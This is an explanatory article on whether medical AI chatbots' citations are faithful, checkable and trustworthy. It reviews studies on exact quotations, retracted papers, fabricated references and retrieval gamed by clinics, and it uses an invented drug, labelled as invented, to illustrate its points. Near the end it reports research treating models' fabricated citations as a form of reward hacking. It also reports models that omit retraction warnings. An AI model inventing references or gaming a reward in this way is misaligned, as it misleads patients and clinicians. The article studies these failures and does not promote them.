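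The model's internal representation of its answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on its decision to cite the document. It should have been if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing may be a separate process that runs alongside answering, so a model could cite a document because it mentions the right name, whether or not the answer came from it.

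They tested this by adjusting the components they had found. Strengthening them by 20% produced over 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on its answers, as one would expect if citing and answering are separate processes. Weakening another set by 40% removed 9 of 13 citations that should not have been there.

The case isn't proven, however, because Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers and so can't show how far the two processes overlap. They also found that strengthening the same components on harder questions, which draw on several documents, raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%. This suggests that the components affect more than where citations are placed.

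The test may also have encouraged name matching, because the unrelated documents were about different subjects and a matching name was enough to identify the right one. A harder test would include a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. The medical equivalent is a trial that tested the drug in question on a different kind of patient. If a larger model also relies on matching names, it would wrongly cite this kind of source. We can't tell from one small model answering trivia questions whether current medical systems work this way.

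*From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) describes a method that identifies the sources for summaries of clinical records from the model's attention, instead of asking the model to report them. Attention is how heavily the model weights each part of the input as it writes, and it also helps detect statements that the record doesn't support. Using attention is closer to observing what the model did, although strong attention to a passage doesn't prove that the passage determined the wording.

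### Does it matter if the source supports the claim?

A doctor who finds the chatbot's 20 mg dose on the label has confirmed it, and it makes no difference to her patient whether the chatbot read the label before or after writing the number. People also write down things they know and then look up references for them, and nobody considers that dishonest if the reference is good. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that contributed to it. It links supporting sources to fact-checking and suggests that contributing sources are useful for debugging, such as finding the training documents behind a medical model's wrong answers. On this view, faithfulness is mainly the developer's concern, and requiring faithful citations could leave readers worse off by ruling out searches like the second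 one in MedCite, which greatly improved support.

Faithfulness to retrieved documents can also reduce accuracy. GPT-4o gave the right verdict on prolactin from memory and the wrong one when it followed a retrieved passage. But a doctor who looks up that passage can at least see where the limit of 25 came from and that it doesn't apply to her patient.

The argument that a source need only support the answer depends on readers opening the source and being able to judge it. For other readers, a citation that the system found by searching for agreement with its answer is weaker evidence than it appears.

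How much weaker depends on how easily a search finds a source for a false claim. Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's claims are true, and that a search finds an agreeing document for 90% of the true ones. If it also finds one for 10% of the false claims, 97% of the claims with a citation will be true. If it finds one for 60% of the false claims, only 86% will be, not much better than the original 80%. The second case is a real danger on the web, which is so large and where outdated advice stays online for years. A search for "orbelamine 20 mg" will tend to find pages containing "20 mg", and may never return the notice that lowered the limit.

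Searching afterwards can avoid some of this if the system also looks for documents that disagree with the answer and corrects the answer when it finds them. The citation would then reflect a check, though it still would not count as faithful. Whether contrary evidence could have changed the answer matters most to a reader who won't open the source.

A patient can't test whether an answer rests on the document it cites, but a hospital choosing a system could. It could change a dose in a test copy of the document collection and ask the same question again. If the system still gives the old dose and cites the altered document, the dose didn't come from the cited text.

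## Whether an exact quotation lets a reader check the claim

A faithful citation can still be hard to check. The 2025 American guideline on high blood pressure is 105 journal pages long. If a chatbot cites the whole document for one dose, the doctor has to find the sentence that gives the dose, and may not have time to do that between appointments.

In a September 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues examine one remedy, attaching a short, exact quotation from the source to every claim. The reader can then compare the claim with the evidence without opening another document. A program can check whether the quoted words appear in the source.

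Doctors' ratings of how easy an answer is to check are unreliable. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 American doctors compare pairs of answers in a survey run by OpenEvidence. Doctors who compared the same pair barely agreed beyond chance on which answer was easier to verify. Their weighted kappa was 9%, compared with 23% to 38% for accuracy and the other qualities they rated (0% means chance agreement and 100% means perfect agreement). One reason may be that about two-thirds of the doctors saw the answers without their citations.

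### From citation to quote to proof

Zhang and colleagues ran a series of tests instead of relying on such impressions. They took 74 subsections from their four guidelines and had GPT-4o-mini write three questions from each, 222 in all. Each set had a factual question, one that described a patient, and one about how to discuss the options with a patient. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the relevant guideline sections for each question once, and all fourteen models answered from those same sections, so differences between the models come from how they wrote and quoted.

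The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quote after each clinical claim. A filter removed sentences that made no checkable claim, and the rest went through three tests:

1. *Does the claim have a citation?* A citation counts only for the nearest claim before it, so a row of citations at the end of an answer covers only the last claim.
2. *Is the quote exact?* A program searches the cited section for the quoted words. It ignores small differences in capitals, spacing and symbols. It also accepts a quote with an ellipsis if the remaining pieces appear in the section in the same order.
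3. *Does the quote establish the whole claim?* Of the guideline, the judge model sees only the exact quotes, so support elsewhere in the cited section doesn't count, although it would in SourceCheckup.

The result is what Zhang and colleagues call the certified claim rate:

certified claim rate = claims that pass all three tests ÷ all claims.

The table gives the percentage of each model's claims that passed. Its last two columns come from follow-up experiments described below.

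| Model | Has a citation | Has an exact quote | Passes all three tests | After a search for better quotes | Passes all three with a reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0 | 99.8 | 66.8 | 90.0 | 67.9 |
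| GPT-5.4-mini | 100.0 | 96.5 | 60.3 | 92.6 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.5 | 97.9 | 59.2 | 91.2 | 68.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 36.4 | 86.0 | 46.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 36.3 | 81.6 | 47.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 | 45.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 | 30.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 66.1 | 55.2 | 21.1 | 43.3 | 25.8 |
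| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 | 8.3 |

Many of the bottom three models' claims never reached the judge. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, where most of them were not counted. If each citation could cover up to five claims, the share of its claims with a citation would rise from 49.6% to 86.3%. But a third of its quotes also failed the check for exact wording, which moving them wouldn't fix. Claude Haiku 4.5 often built quotes into its own sentences, so removing the citations left fragments, and only 345 of its 792 sentences counted as claims.

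The other eleven models had an exact quote for at least 90% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 copied its quotes almost perfectly, but they fully established only 37.1% of its claims, about half the rate of GPT-5.4. A program that checked only whether quotes were copied exactly would have rated the two models as equally good.

### One claim, step by step

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a woman should be counseled about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. The quote it attached begins "should be counseled about the benefits of low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin" and later mentions preeclampsia.

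The sentence recommends a drug at a stated dose, so it is a checkable claim. It has a citation, and the quoted words appear in the guideline. The judge compares the points in the claim with the quote, which covers the counseling, the dose and the purpose but not the 12 weeks. The claim fails because the quote only partially supports it.

A doctor who reads the quote can confirm the drug and the dose, but has to open the guideline to find out when treatment should start. The certified claim rate doesn't count the parts she can confirm, so it understates how useful the quote is. It is still a reasonable measure of whether she can act on the sentence without looking further.

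### Why most failures are partial

Across the fourteen models, 7,049 claims had at least one exact quote. The quotes fully supported 55% of these claims and partially supported another 43%. They gave no support to 118 claims and contradicted two.

Zhang and colleagues sort the shortfalls, apart from the two contradictions, into four types:

- *Unsupported addition* (87%): the claim includes a point that the quote doesn't mention, such as the 12 weeks.
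- *Strength inflation* (9%): the claim is firmer or more certain than the quote.
- *Scope inflation* (4%): the quote applies to one group of patients and the claim extends it to a wider one.
- *Causal upgrade* (under 1%): the quote reports an association and the claim describes it as a cause.

The most common mismatch is an addition, where the model's sentence includes details that the quotation lacks. A model may put a drug, a dose, a starting date and a reason in a single sentence, while guidelines often spread these over several sentences or a table, so a short quote covers only one or two of them.

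Overstatements are rarer but probably harder for a reader to notice, since the quote mentions the same drug and disease as the claim. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* examines this problem in answers based on four European colorectal guidelines. GPT-5 followed the guidelines closely whether a recommendation was strong or weak. It conveyed the difference in strength better when the prompt told it to match its wording to the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence.

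Long claims fail more often because they contain more points to support. About half of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But Claude Opus 5 also did worse on claims of similar length. Its quotes fully supported 59.3% of claims under 25 words, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.4, and 28.1% of the longest claims, compared with 72.1%. If Claude Opus 5 had kept its success rate at each length but matched GPT-5.4's mix of lengths, its overall rate for quoted claims would have risen from 37.8% to about 45%, still far below GPT-5.4's 76.9%. Claim length, at least as measured in these broad bands, therefore explains only about a sixth of the gap.

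Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work*, found a similar gap between how often quotes were exact and how often they were sufficient, on a simpler task. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 read the abstracts of 200 cancer trials and decided whether each trial accepted patients with localized disease, metastatic disease or both. When the prompt also required a supporting quote, 83.3% to 91.2% of runs gave an exact one, depending on the model. A judge model rated the quotes as supporting only 48.0% to 78.8% of the decisions that came with evidence. These decisions had few parts, so long sentences can't be the main reason for the gap.

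Requiring a quote also made the models give a usable answer slightly less often. For Gemini, the share of usable answers fell from 98.3% to 92.8%. But accuracy improved when Windisch and colleagues kept only the decisions that the judge rated as supported. A quote can therefore help determine which answers to hold back, even if no reader looks at it.

### The missing evidence was usually there

Zhang and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 5 had invented the points that its quotes left out or had failed to quote the evidence for them. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash each of the 345 partially supported claims that contained an unsupported addition, along with all the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read. DeepSeek had to copy out passages that together supported the whole claim, and a program checked that the passages were exact.

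The search found such passages for 316 of the 345 claims. Adding these to the 244 claims that had already passed gives 560 of 658, or 85.1%. Of the remaining 98 claims, Claude Opus 5 had given no exact quote for 13 and had overstated the evidence in 54. The search found nothing sufficient for another 29, and the original quotes gave no support at all to the other two.

So the problem is mostly the choice of quotes. Developers could repair many answers, without changing their advice, by adding a second step that looks for better quotes. This step would help the weakest models much less. GPT-4.1-mini reached only 29.3% after the search, because most of its claims had no exact quote and the search covered only claims that already had partial support.

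The 85.1% figure may be somewhat too high. DeepSeek both searched for the passages and decided whether they were sufficient, and a model asked to find support may accept a passage that only partly supports the claim. The result also doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 took the extra points from the guideline. It may have learned about the 12 weeks in training, in which case a better quote would make the claim easier to check but wouldn't make the citation faithful.

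The prompt also caused some of the failures, because it asked for a short quote while the judge required the quote to support every point in the claim. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for a passage that supported every point, Claude Opus 5's certified claim rate rose from 37.1% to 54.0% and GPT-5.4's from 75.6% to 88.2%, but GPT-4.1-mini's fell to 8.3%. Quotes became about 27% longer on average.

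Some of Claude Opus 5's improvement was probably luck. It scored 43.4% and 43.2% in two further runs with the original prompt, so 37.1% was the lowest of its three results. Its gain over the average of those three is about 13 points instead of 17. Scores for several other models also moved by five points or more between runs, so the order of neighboring models in the table is unreliable.

### How far the figures apply

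The test is easier than ordinary clinical use. GPT-4o-mini wrote each question from a subsection that contained the answer, and the retrieval step usually found that subsection. Real questions are often vaguer, and the guidelines may not contain the answers. Zhang and colleagues call the setup close to a best case.

The judge was also slightly too strict. Two of the researchers rated 70 of the same claims without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with all 30 of its findings of full support, but thought four or five of the 30 claims it had rated partially supported were fully supported. If the judge was wrong about the same share of Claude Opus 5's partially supported claims, the model's certified claim rate would be about 45% to 47%. Another judge, Grok 4.3, was even stricter, but it also rated GPT-5.4's claims fully supported more than twice as often as Claude Opus 5's.

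### Exact words out of context

An exact quote can still mislead if it leaves out the words around it. The full aspirin recommendation in the American Heart Association's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* applies to people with hypertension who are pregnant or planning a pregnancy. Claude Opus 5's quote starts partway through that sentence and omits this group. The omission does no harm if the woman has hypertension, but if she doesn't, the quote still appears to recommend aspirin for her, and neither the program nor the judge can detect the missing condition.

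The rule on ellipses allows a worse error, in which a quote reverses the meaning of its source. For example, a guideline on orbelamine, the invented drug from earlier, might say, "Orbelamine is safe in most patients but can be fatal in adults with kidney disease." A chatbot could quote this as "Orbelamine is safe ... in adults with kidney disease", and the program would accept it because both pieces appear in the right order. At most 7% of any model's quotes in the study used an ellipsis, but a medical product could reasonably forbid them. The product could also show the whole sentence or paragraph with the quoted words highlighted, which would have let readers see the condition on the aspirin advice.

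Another design builds the answer from source sentences. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes VerbatimRAG, a framework that returns only passages copied from the documents. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, applied the idea to questions about hospital patients' records. A language model picked the relevant sentences and wrote an answer template, and the system inserted the sentences into the template word for word. The answers had to stay under 75 words, so a model often had to shorten the result, and the final text was not always verbatim.

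Copying whole sentences doesn't make the answer right, because the model still chooses the sentences and writes the words that introduce them. In a test on patient records, only about half of the sentences the system cited had been marked essential by human annotators. One example answer says that an emergency operation "was performed due to" three things, and the third is a sentence reporting that the patient's wound is healing well. The record contains that sentence, but a wound from the operation can't have been a reason for operating. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that the template can introduce errors, and say that studies with clinicians are still needed to show whether such answers meet their needs. Zhang and colleagues didn't test readers either, so their results don't show whether doctors check answers faster, or catch more mistakes, when they can see the quotes.

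## Whether the source itself deserves belief

An exact quotation shows what a source says but gives the reader no reason to believe it, so a chatbot can pass every check described so far while accurately reporting a source that is wrong.

The quoted text often doesn't show that a source is unreliable. A journal may have retracted the article, while copies without the retraction notice stay online. An old guideline may give a dose that regulators have since reduced. A clinic that sells a treatment may leave out the trials in which the treatment failed.

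A weak study can mislead even when everyone reports it honestly. Suppose 12 people with migraine take orbelamine, the invented drug from earlier, and nine have fewer attacks after three months. A chatbot writes, "In one study, 75% of patients improved on orbelamine," and cites the study. The sentence is true and the study fully supports it, but the result is almost no evidence that the drug works. People tend to join a migraine study when their attacks are at their worst, so many of the nine would probably have improved anyway, and nobody can tell how many without a comparison group.

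### When two sound sources disagree

Readers are harder to protect when the cited source is sound. Suppose good trials show that when 1,000 people with frequent migraine take orbelamine for a year, the drug brings substantial relief to 150 and injures the livers of five. A society of neurologists recommends it because its members mostly treat patients for whom other drugs have failed. A panel of family doctors advises against it because a cheaper drug helps nearly as many people without the risk to the liver. Both groups have read the same trials correctly, but they have different patients in mind and disagree about how much relief justifies a liver injury.

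A woman who has never tried a migraine drug asks a chatbot whether orbelamine helps. It replies that a current guideline from neurologists recommends the drug, and it quotes the guideline exactly. Another patient asks whether orbelamine is dangerous, and the search returns a guideline from family doctors because it matches that question better. The two patients get opposite advice with equally good citations. Both need to know that the guidelines differ and why, so swapping one guideline for the other wouldn't help. Checking an answer against its cited source can't detect that the system left out a conflicting guideline.

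Google sometimes shows conflicting answers on one page. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care to compare AI Overviews with featured snippets, short passages that Google takes from a web page and displays prominently. When both appeared on the same results page, they were inconsistent in 33% of cases. Some of these conflicts may be errors rather than disagreements between good sources, but a reader who saw only one of the answers would have had no sign of an error or a disagreement.

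Sound advice can also be unsuitable for a reader in another country. A good American guideline, for example, may recommend a drug or test that a patient in Nigeria can't get. Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, collected Google's AI summaries for health searches in 12 countries in May 2026. For searches in English, the share of cited sources with a local web address was 41.3% in the United Kingdom, 2.3% in India and 0.2% in Nigeria. In South Korea, switching from English to Korean raised the share from 2.7% to 36.4%. These figures probably miss some local institutions, such as hospitals with a .com or .org address.

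### Retracted papers

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots warn users about retractions. They turned the conclusion of each of 93 retracted research articles on stem cells into a question, such as which study concludes that a certain stem cell product may help treat glioblastoma, a brain cancer. They put every question to ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 in 2025.

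| Model | Answers based on a retracted article | Answers that mentioned the retraction | Answers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 of 93 | 46 or 47 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 of 93 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 of 93 | 0 | 82 |

The paper gives both 46 and 47 for ChatGPT's warnings. It also gives both 53 and 69 for the number of retracted articles Grok 3 used. Grok 3 and ChatGPT had 59 such articles in common, so 69 must be closer to the truth.

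The question in this test asked for the retracted article, so an answer was right to name it but should also have mentioned the retraction. ChatGPT left out the retraction in more than a third of the answers that relied on retracted work, and Grok 3 did so in more than half. DeepSeek usually made up an article instead of finding the real one, so its single use of a retracted article is not evidence of caution.

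When ChatGPT warned about a retracted article, it explained why the journal had retracted it and advised caution. None of the models wrongly described any of 20 sound articles as retracted, so a warning is evidence that an article has been retracted.

The 80% figure for ChatGPT doesn't estimate how often it relies on retracted work in ordinary use. A patient who asks whether stem cells can treat brain cancer isn't asking for a particular paper, so the model could draw on many. The test also covered only one field, ran each question once and used models that have since been replaced.

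### Clinics that sell the treatment

Businesses that sell stem cell treatment may pose a more immediate risk to patients looking for it. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a study, published in November 2026, that tested six chatbots. The researchers asked about stem cells for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, with questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" They ran 540 queries from London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto, and the chatbots returned 5,025 links.

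Of these links, 23.4% led to for-profit businesses selling treatments to consumers, 49.1% to research institutions and only 3.7% to government and other public institutions. The for-profit share was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. The announcement does not name the model versions. Since the chatbots answered the same kinds of questions, the large differences suggest that developers can do a lot to keep sellers out of the links.

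Of the for-profit links, 17.3% led to clinics offering applied behavior analysis, a therapy for autistic people that has nothing to do with stem cells. The researchers, who hadn't asked about this therapy, believe the clinics wrote pages about stem cells to appear in related searches. Businesses can easily influence a retrieval system this way because it looks for text that matches the question, and they can write such text deliberately.

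The researchers counted where the links led, so their results don't show whether the chatbots recommended the treatments. A chatbot could link to a clinic while warning that the clinic's treatment is unproven. But a parent who follows the link still arrives at a sales page. Jeremy Snyder, who led the study, says many of the stem cell businesses make unsupported claims about what they can treat.

### What chatbots cite for common operations

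Stem cell treatment is marketed unusually aggressively, so chatbots may cite a better mix of sources for routine questions. In *Trust, truth and transparency*, Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026) put six questions about general surgery to nine chatbots on August 20, 2025. The questions covered topics such as the signs of appendicitis and the risks of gallbladder removal. Each chatbot answered every question twice, once with a request for references and once without. The three researchers, all clinicians, rated the quality of the 1,249 references from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

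ChatGPT-5 had the lowest average, at 2.39. It gave about 74 references, all when asked for them. More than half led to health information portals, news sites or blogs, and Wikipedia appeared 11 times. ChatGPT-5 Think, a version of the same model with more reasoning and searching, averaged 4.49, and 47.3% of its references were journal articles. A user's choice of setting can therefore make a large difference to the sources she gets. (The study's summary names Perplexity Research as the best for quality, but its average of 4.08 was lower than those of ChatGPT-5 Think and three other chatbots.)

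A chatbot can cite good sources and still invent many others. Grok 3's references scored 4.28, but Sidhu and colleagues classed 34% of them as hallucinated, a category that included both irrelevant and fabricated works.

The quality scores mostly followed the type of source, and chatbots that cited more journal articles tended to score higher. Source type is a reasonable rough guide, but a journal article can report a weak study. A hospital leaflet may be more useful than a trial to someone who wants to know when she can lift her child after a hernia operation.

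### What AI search summaries cite

Zha and Chang found that Google's AI Overviews in the United States cited YouTube more often than any other site, ahead of the Mayo Clinic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the World Health Organization. *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites*, a study of German searches by the search-marketing company SE Ranking, also found that YouTube was the most-cited site, although it ranked only 11th in ordinary search results. More than 65% of the sources came from websites without formal medical review or similar safeguards. The five most-cited sites included Praktischer Arzt, which is mainly a job site for doctors.

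According to NDTV, Google said in its defense that many health authorities and licensed professionals publish on YouTube, and that the German study was a single snapshot from December 2025. Data from Zha and Chang partly support the first point. The most-cited YouTube channels for English searches belonged to hospitals and health systems, led by Mass General Brigham with 53 citations, but The Infographics Show, a general-interest channel, had 20. A reader therefore has to check which channel a YouTube citation comes from.

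Agnoli and colleagues compared AI Overviews with Google's ordinary results for their September 2026 questions, a comparison needed to tell whether the overviews have lowered the quality of what people see. Overviews that cited sources averaged 8.5 each but included only 44.4% of the pages in Google's top five results. They cited commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline more often, while the ordinary results contained more pages from academic health systems and government services.

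They then scored the pages on six criteria from two established checklists for health websites, such as whether a page names a qualified author, gives its dates and discloses funding. The pages cited by AI Overviews did worse on four criteria and about equally on the other two. The largest difference was 0.19 standard deviations, so readers have lost only a little quality by this measure.

### Invented references in published papers

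Published research can also contain false references, and a chatbot may then pass on claims that depend on them. Topaz's team looked for such references in PubMed Central, a free archive of complete biomedical articles, and published the audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP, the team checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. By 2025 it was one paper in 458, and for the first seven weeks of 2026 the figure was one in 277.

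Most of the affected papers (2,564) had only one or two fabricated references. At the other extreme, 18 of the 30 references checked in a 2025 paper on rerouting urine after surgery were fabricated. These 18 were tailored to the paper's narrow subject and listed real urologists as authors.

The true number could be somewhat lower or much higher. The system's 91% accuracy figure comes from a blind check of 500 entries, according to the text that beSpacific reproduces. That figure implies that a few hundred of the 4,046 works may exist. But the check did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed, and the auditors excluded the 23% of references that had no PMID. An invented work has no PMID of its own, so the audit could catch one only if it carried another article's PMID.

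The timing suggests that language models are a major cause of the fabricated references. The rate stayed at about four per 10,000 papers throughout 2023 and rose sharply from mid-2024. The auditors attribute the delay to the 100 to 200 days between submission and publication. But ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so that lag explains a delay only until about mid-2023. Authors must also have taken time to adopt the tools and write their papers.

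*Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (Practical Neurology, 2026) notes that the audit could not determine why the rate rose. Besides language models, the auditors list deliberate misconduct, paper mills and changes in which journals the archive includes as possible causes. They found 11 papers in one surgical journal with the same two core authors and 15 fabricated references, on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria, a pattern that fits a paper mill. If the archive added journals with weaker checks, the rate would rise even if nobody wrote differently. The causes can also overlap, since a paper mill may use a language model.

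### How a chatbot passes them on

Suppose a review article states that orbelamine is safe in kidney disease and cites Marrow and Teague, the made-up paper from earlier. The journal publishes the review, and PubMed Central adds it. When a patient asks about orbelamine and her kidneys, a RAG system may retrieve that passage, repeat the claim and cite the review.

This citation would pass every earlier test because the review exists, its PMID is correct, and an exact quotation supports the claim. The patient who opens the link would discover the problem only by looking up the review's own reference, which the chatbot's answer doesn't mention.

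Review articles are a likely route because they depend heavily on other people's work and cover broad questions of the kind patients ask. They also had a higher rate of fabricated references than other papers in the audit, at 16.7 per 10,000 papers versus 10.6. A false reference in the introduction to a trial report may do less damage, since the trial has its own data.

The problem is worse when an invented study becomes part of the evidence. *Confabulated references in the age of AI* (Fiorillo, 2026) describes how a systematic review could include trials that never took place, and how other researchers could then cite the review or pool its results. In Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), Topaz says some of the fabricated references his team found already appear in systematic reviews that inform care.

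*Retraction* (Khalpey, King and Abraham, 2026) withdraws the trio's systematic review of small language models in healthcare. The journal found that 25 of the review's 35 included studies, labeled "[Placeholder]" in the tables, matched no identifiable publication. Khalpey, King and Abraham accepted this finding but wanted to correct the review instead of retracting it. The notice doesn't explain how the placeholders got there.

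### Restricting the collection

A developer can limit the system's searches to approved sources, such as Almanac's list of medical websites. This would exclude the stem cell clinics and the job site for doctors. Lotan and colleagues did not confirm any invented references from OpenEvidence, but *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* notes that the company has not revealed its source data, so outsiders can't tell what the collection leaves out.

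Limiting a model to approved sources works less well against bad papers that appear in reputable ones. All 2,810 papers in the Lancet audit came from PubMed Central, which a developer would probably approve. Limiting the model to guidelines would be safer, but Jin and colleagues found that guidelines occasionally cite articles that contradict their advice.

A narrow collection can also leave out good evidence. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* (2026), chatbots can typically access only free scientific articles, which make up 30% to 50% of published studies. If the best trial is behind a paywall, the system may cite a weaker one that is free.

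### Grading the evidence

A system could rank the sources in the collection by how well their methods suit the question. If the question is whether a drug works, a large randomized trial would outrank the study of 12 people taking orbelamine, and the system could note in its answer that the smaller study had no comparison group.

Grading a page by its visible features, such as a named author or a recent date, is much easier but seems to achieve little. Agnoli and colleagues scored sources with two checklists and compared the scores with how accurate and complete the answers were, judged against criteria written by physicians. The correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rise together perfectly, was 0.10 for one checklist and −0.05 for the other. One reason may be that consumer health sites and blogs often name their authors, whether or not their advice is right.

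These checklists describe how a publisher presents a page, so grading sources by study design might work better, but the system would have to read each study's methods and judge them correctly. Even perfect grading would not settle the disagreement between the neurologists and the family doctors, because both groups' guidelines rest on good trials. When guidelines conflict like this, the system has to search for opposing advice and present both sides.

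### Checking for retractions

Yao and colleagues suggest training models to recognize the retraction marker, which appears on the first page of almost all retracted articles. This would help when the system retrieves a marked copy. A model that answers without retrieving articles can't detect a retraction made after its training, so a more dependable method is to check every cited article against a current list of retractions just before showing the answer.

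Checking for retractions takes little effort, but it depends on journals acting. At the time of the Lancet audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing, so a retraction check would have passed at least 2,765 of them. It would also pass a review that looks sound but relies on a retracted trial, unless the system checked the review's references too.

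The auditors want publishers to verify references before peer review and to check those in papers already published. They also propose that indexes such as PubMed include in a paper's record information about how reliable its references are. A chatbot could read that information when it retrieves the paper, and avoid using a review whose main evidence nobody can find.

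## Whether referenced answers are more often true

Developers commonly rely on retrieval with displayed sources as the main protection against errors in medical chatbots, as Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, observe. The argument that it makes answers more accurate has three premises:

1. Retrieval gives the model better information than it has in memory.
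2. The model uses that information in its answer.
3. Having to cite a source keeps the model from making claims it can't support.

Only the last premise is about citing. A system could use retrieved documents to give the patient a better answer without showing any references.

Retrieval raised accuracy in the test by Wang and colleagues but not in the one by Kim and colleagues.

Requiring a model to cite sources could plausibly keep it from making unsupported claims, but this is not certain. Suppose a model is about to state a maximum dose of orbelamine, the invented drug, and none of its documents mentions one. If it has to cite a source, it may leave the dose out, or it may state the dose anyway and cite a document about the drug that doesn't give it.

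A model that makes fewer claims to avoid errors may also leave out true ones. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, eight of them true, and the model drops five, including both false ones. The remaining five are all true, but the reader has lost three true claims and may have needed one of them. A fair test therefore has to count missing true claims as well as false ones.

Citing can't restrain anything if it happens after the model has finished its answer, as in MedCite's second search.

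### Separating retrieval from citing

To separate the two effects, a researcher would need four versions of the same model answering the same questions:

| | No citations requested | Citations required |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | A | B |
| Documents provided | C | D |

The difference between C and A is the effect of retrieval. The difference between D and C is the effect of citing when the model has documents, and the difference between B and A is its effect when the model answers from memory. Comparisons of real products usually set something like D against something like A, which combines two effects:

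D − A = (C − A) + (D − C).

If the plain model (A) is right 70% of the time, the model given documents (C) 80%, and the model given documents and required to cite them (D) 78%, then D beats A by eight points even though requiring citations lowers accuracy by two. C and D would need identical documents, and graders should see the answers with the citations removed so that references can't sway their judgment of accuracy.

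A researcher could also test whether the model used the documents by removing them one at a time, as in *ProvenAI* (2026), and checking whether the answer or its citations change.

No one appears to have published a study that tests all four versions on medical questions with doctors grading the answers. Some studies have changed only, or almost only, the instruction to cite.

### Asking for citations and changing nothing else

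*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared a prompt that only asked the question with one that also asked for at least two academic citations, but it counted bad citations instead of wrong answers. Twelve versions of open models answered 900 questions, a third of them medical, from memory.

Nine of the twelve versions had gone through post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Asking these nine for citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or misused citation from 34% to 74%. A third prompt asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources. The rate was 28 points higher with the request for citations than with this third prompt, so longer answers don't explain the whole increase.

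A third of the questions were about works that don't exist, so 74% is not an estimate of how often chatbots invent references in ordinary use. The models were also fairly small, with at most about 70 billion parameters. But the comparison between prompts used the same questions and models, and the effect was about as large on the medical questions as on the others.

A fourth prompt told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Across all twelve versions, 32% of answers to this prompt contained a citation, compared with 67% when the prompt only asked for citations. Asking for citations mostly led the models to produce them rather than hold back, which counts against the restraint premise for answers from memory. However, a claim may be true even if the model invented its reference.

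Users can learn little by asking for sources from products that already search the web. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, added "List your Sources." to some English questions. The average number of citations rose from 16.6 to 19.9, almost entirely because of ChatGPT. Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews gave about as many as before. These counts don't show whether the answers became more accurate, and the audit can't compare answers with and without citations because those given without the request already contained them.

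Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, scored answers with and without citations. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, attach a document identifier and an exact quote to every claim. In the simplest version, they requested this in the prompt. In another, a program repaired quotes that were nearly exact. In the strictest, a program blocked any output that broke the required format. The table shows the scores on BioASQ, the set of biomedical questions.

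| Type of question | No citations | Prompt asks for citations | Quotes repaired | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 38.6 | 81.8 | 69.5 | 63.9 |
| Single fact | 36.7 | 42.2 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
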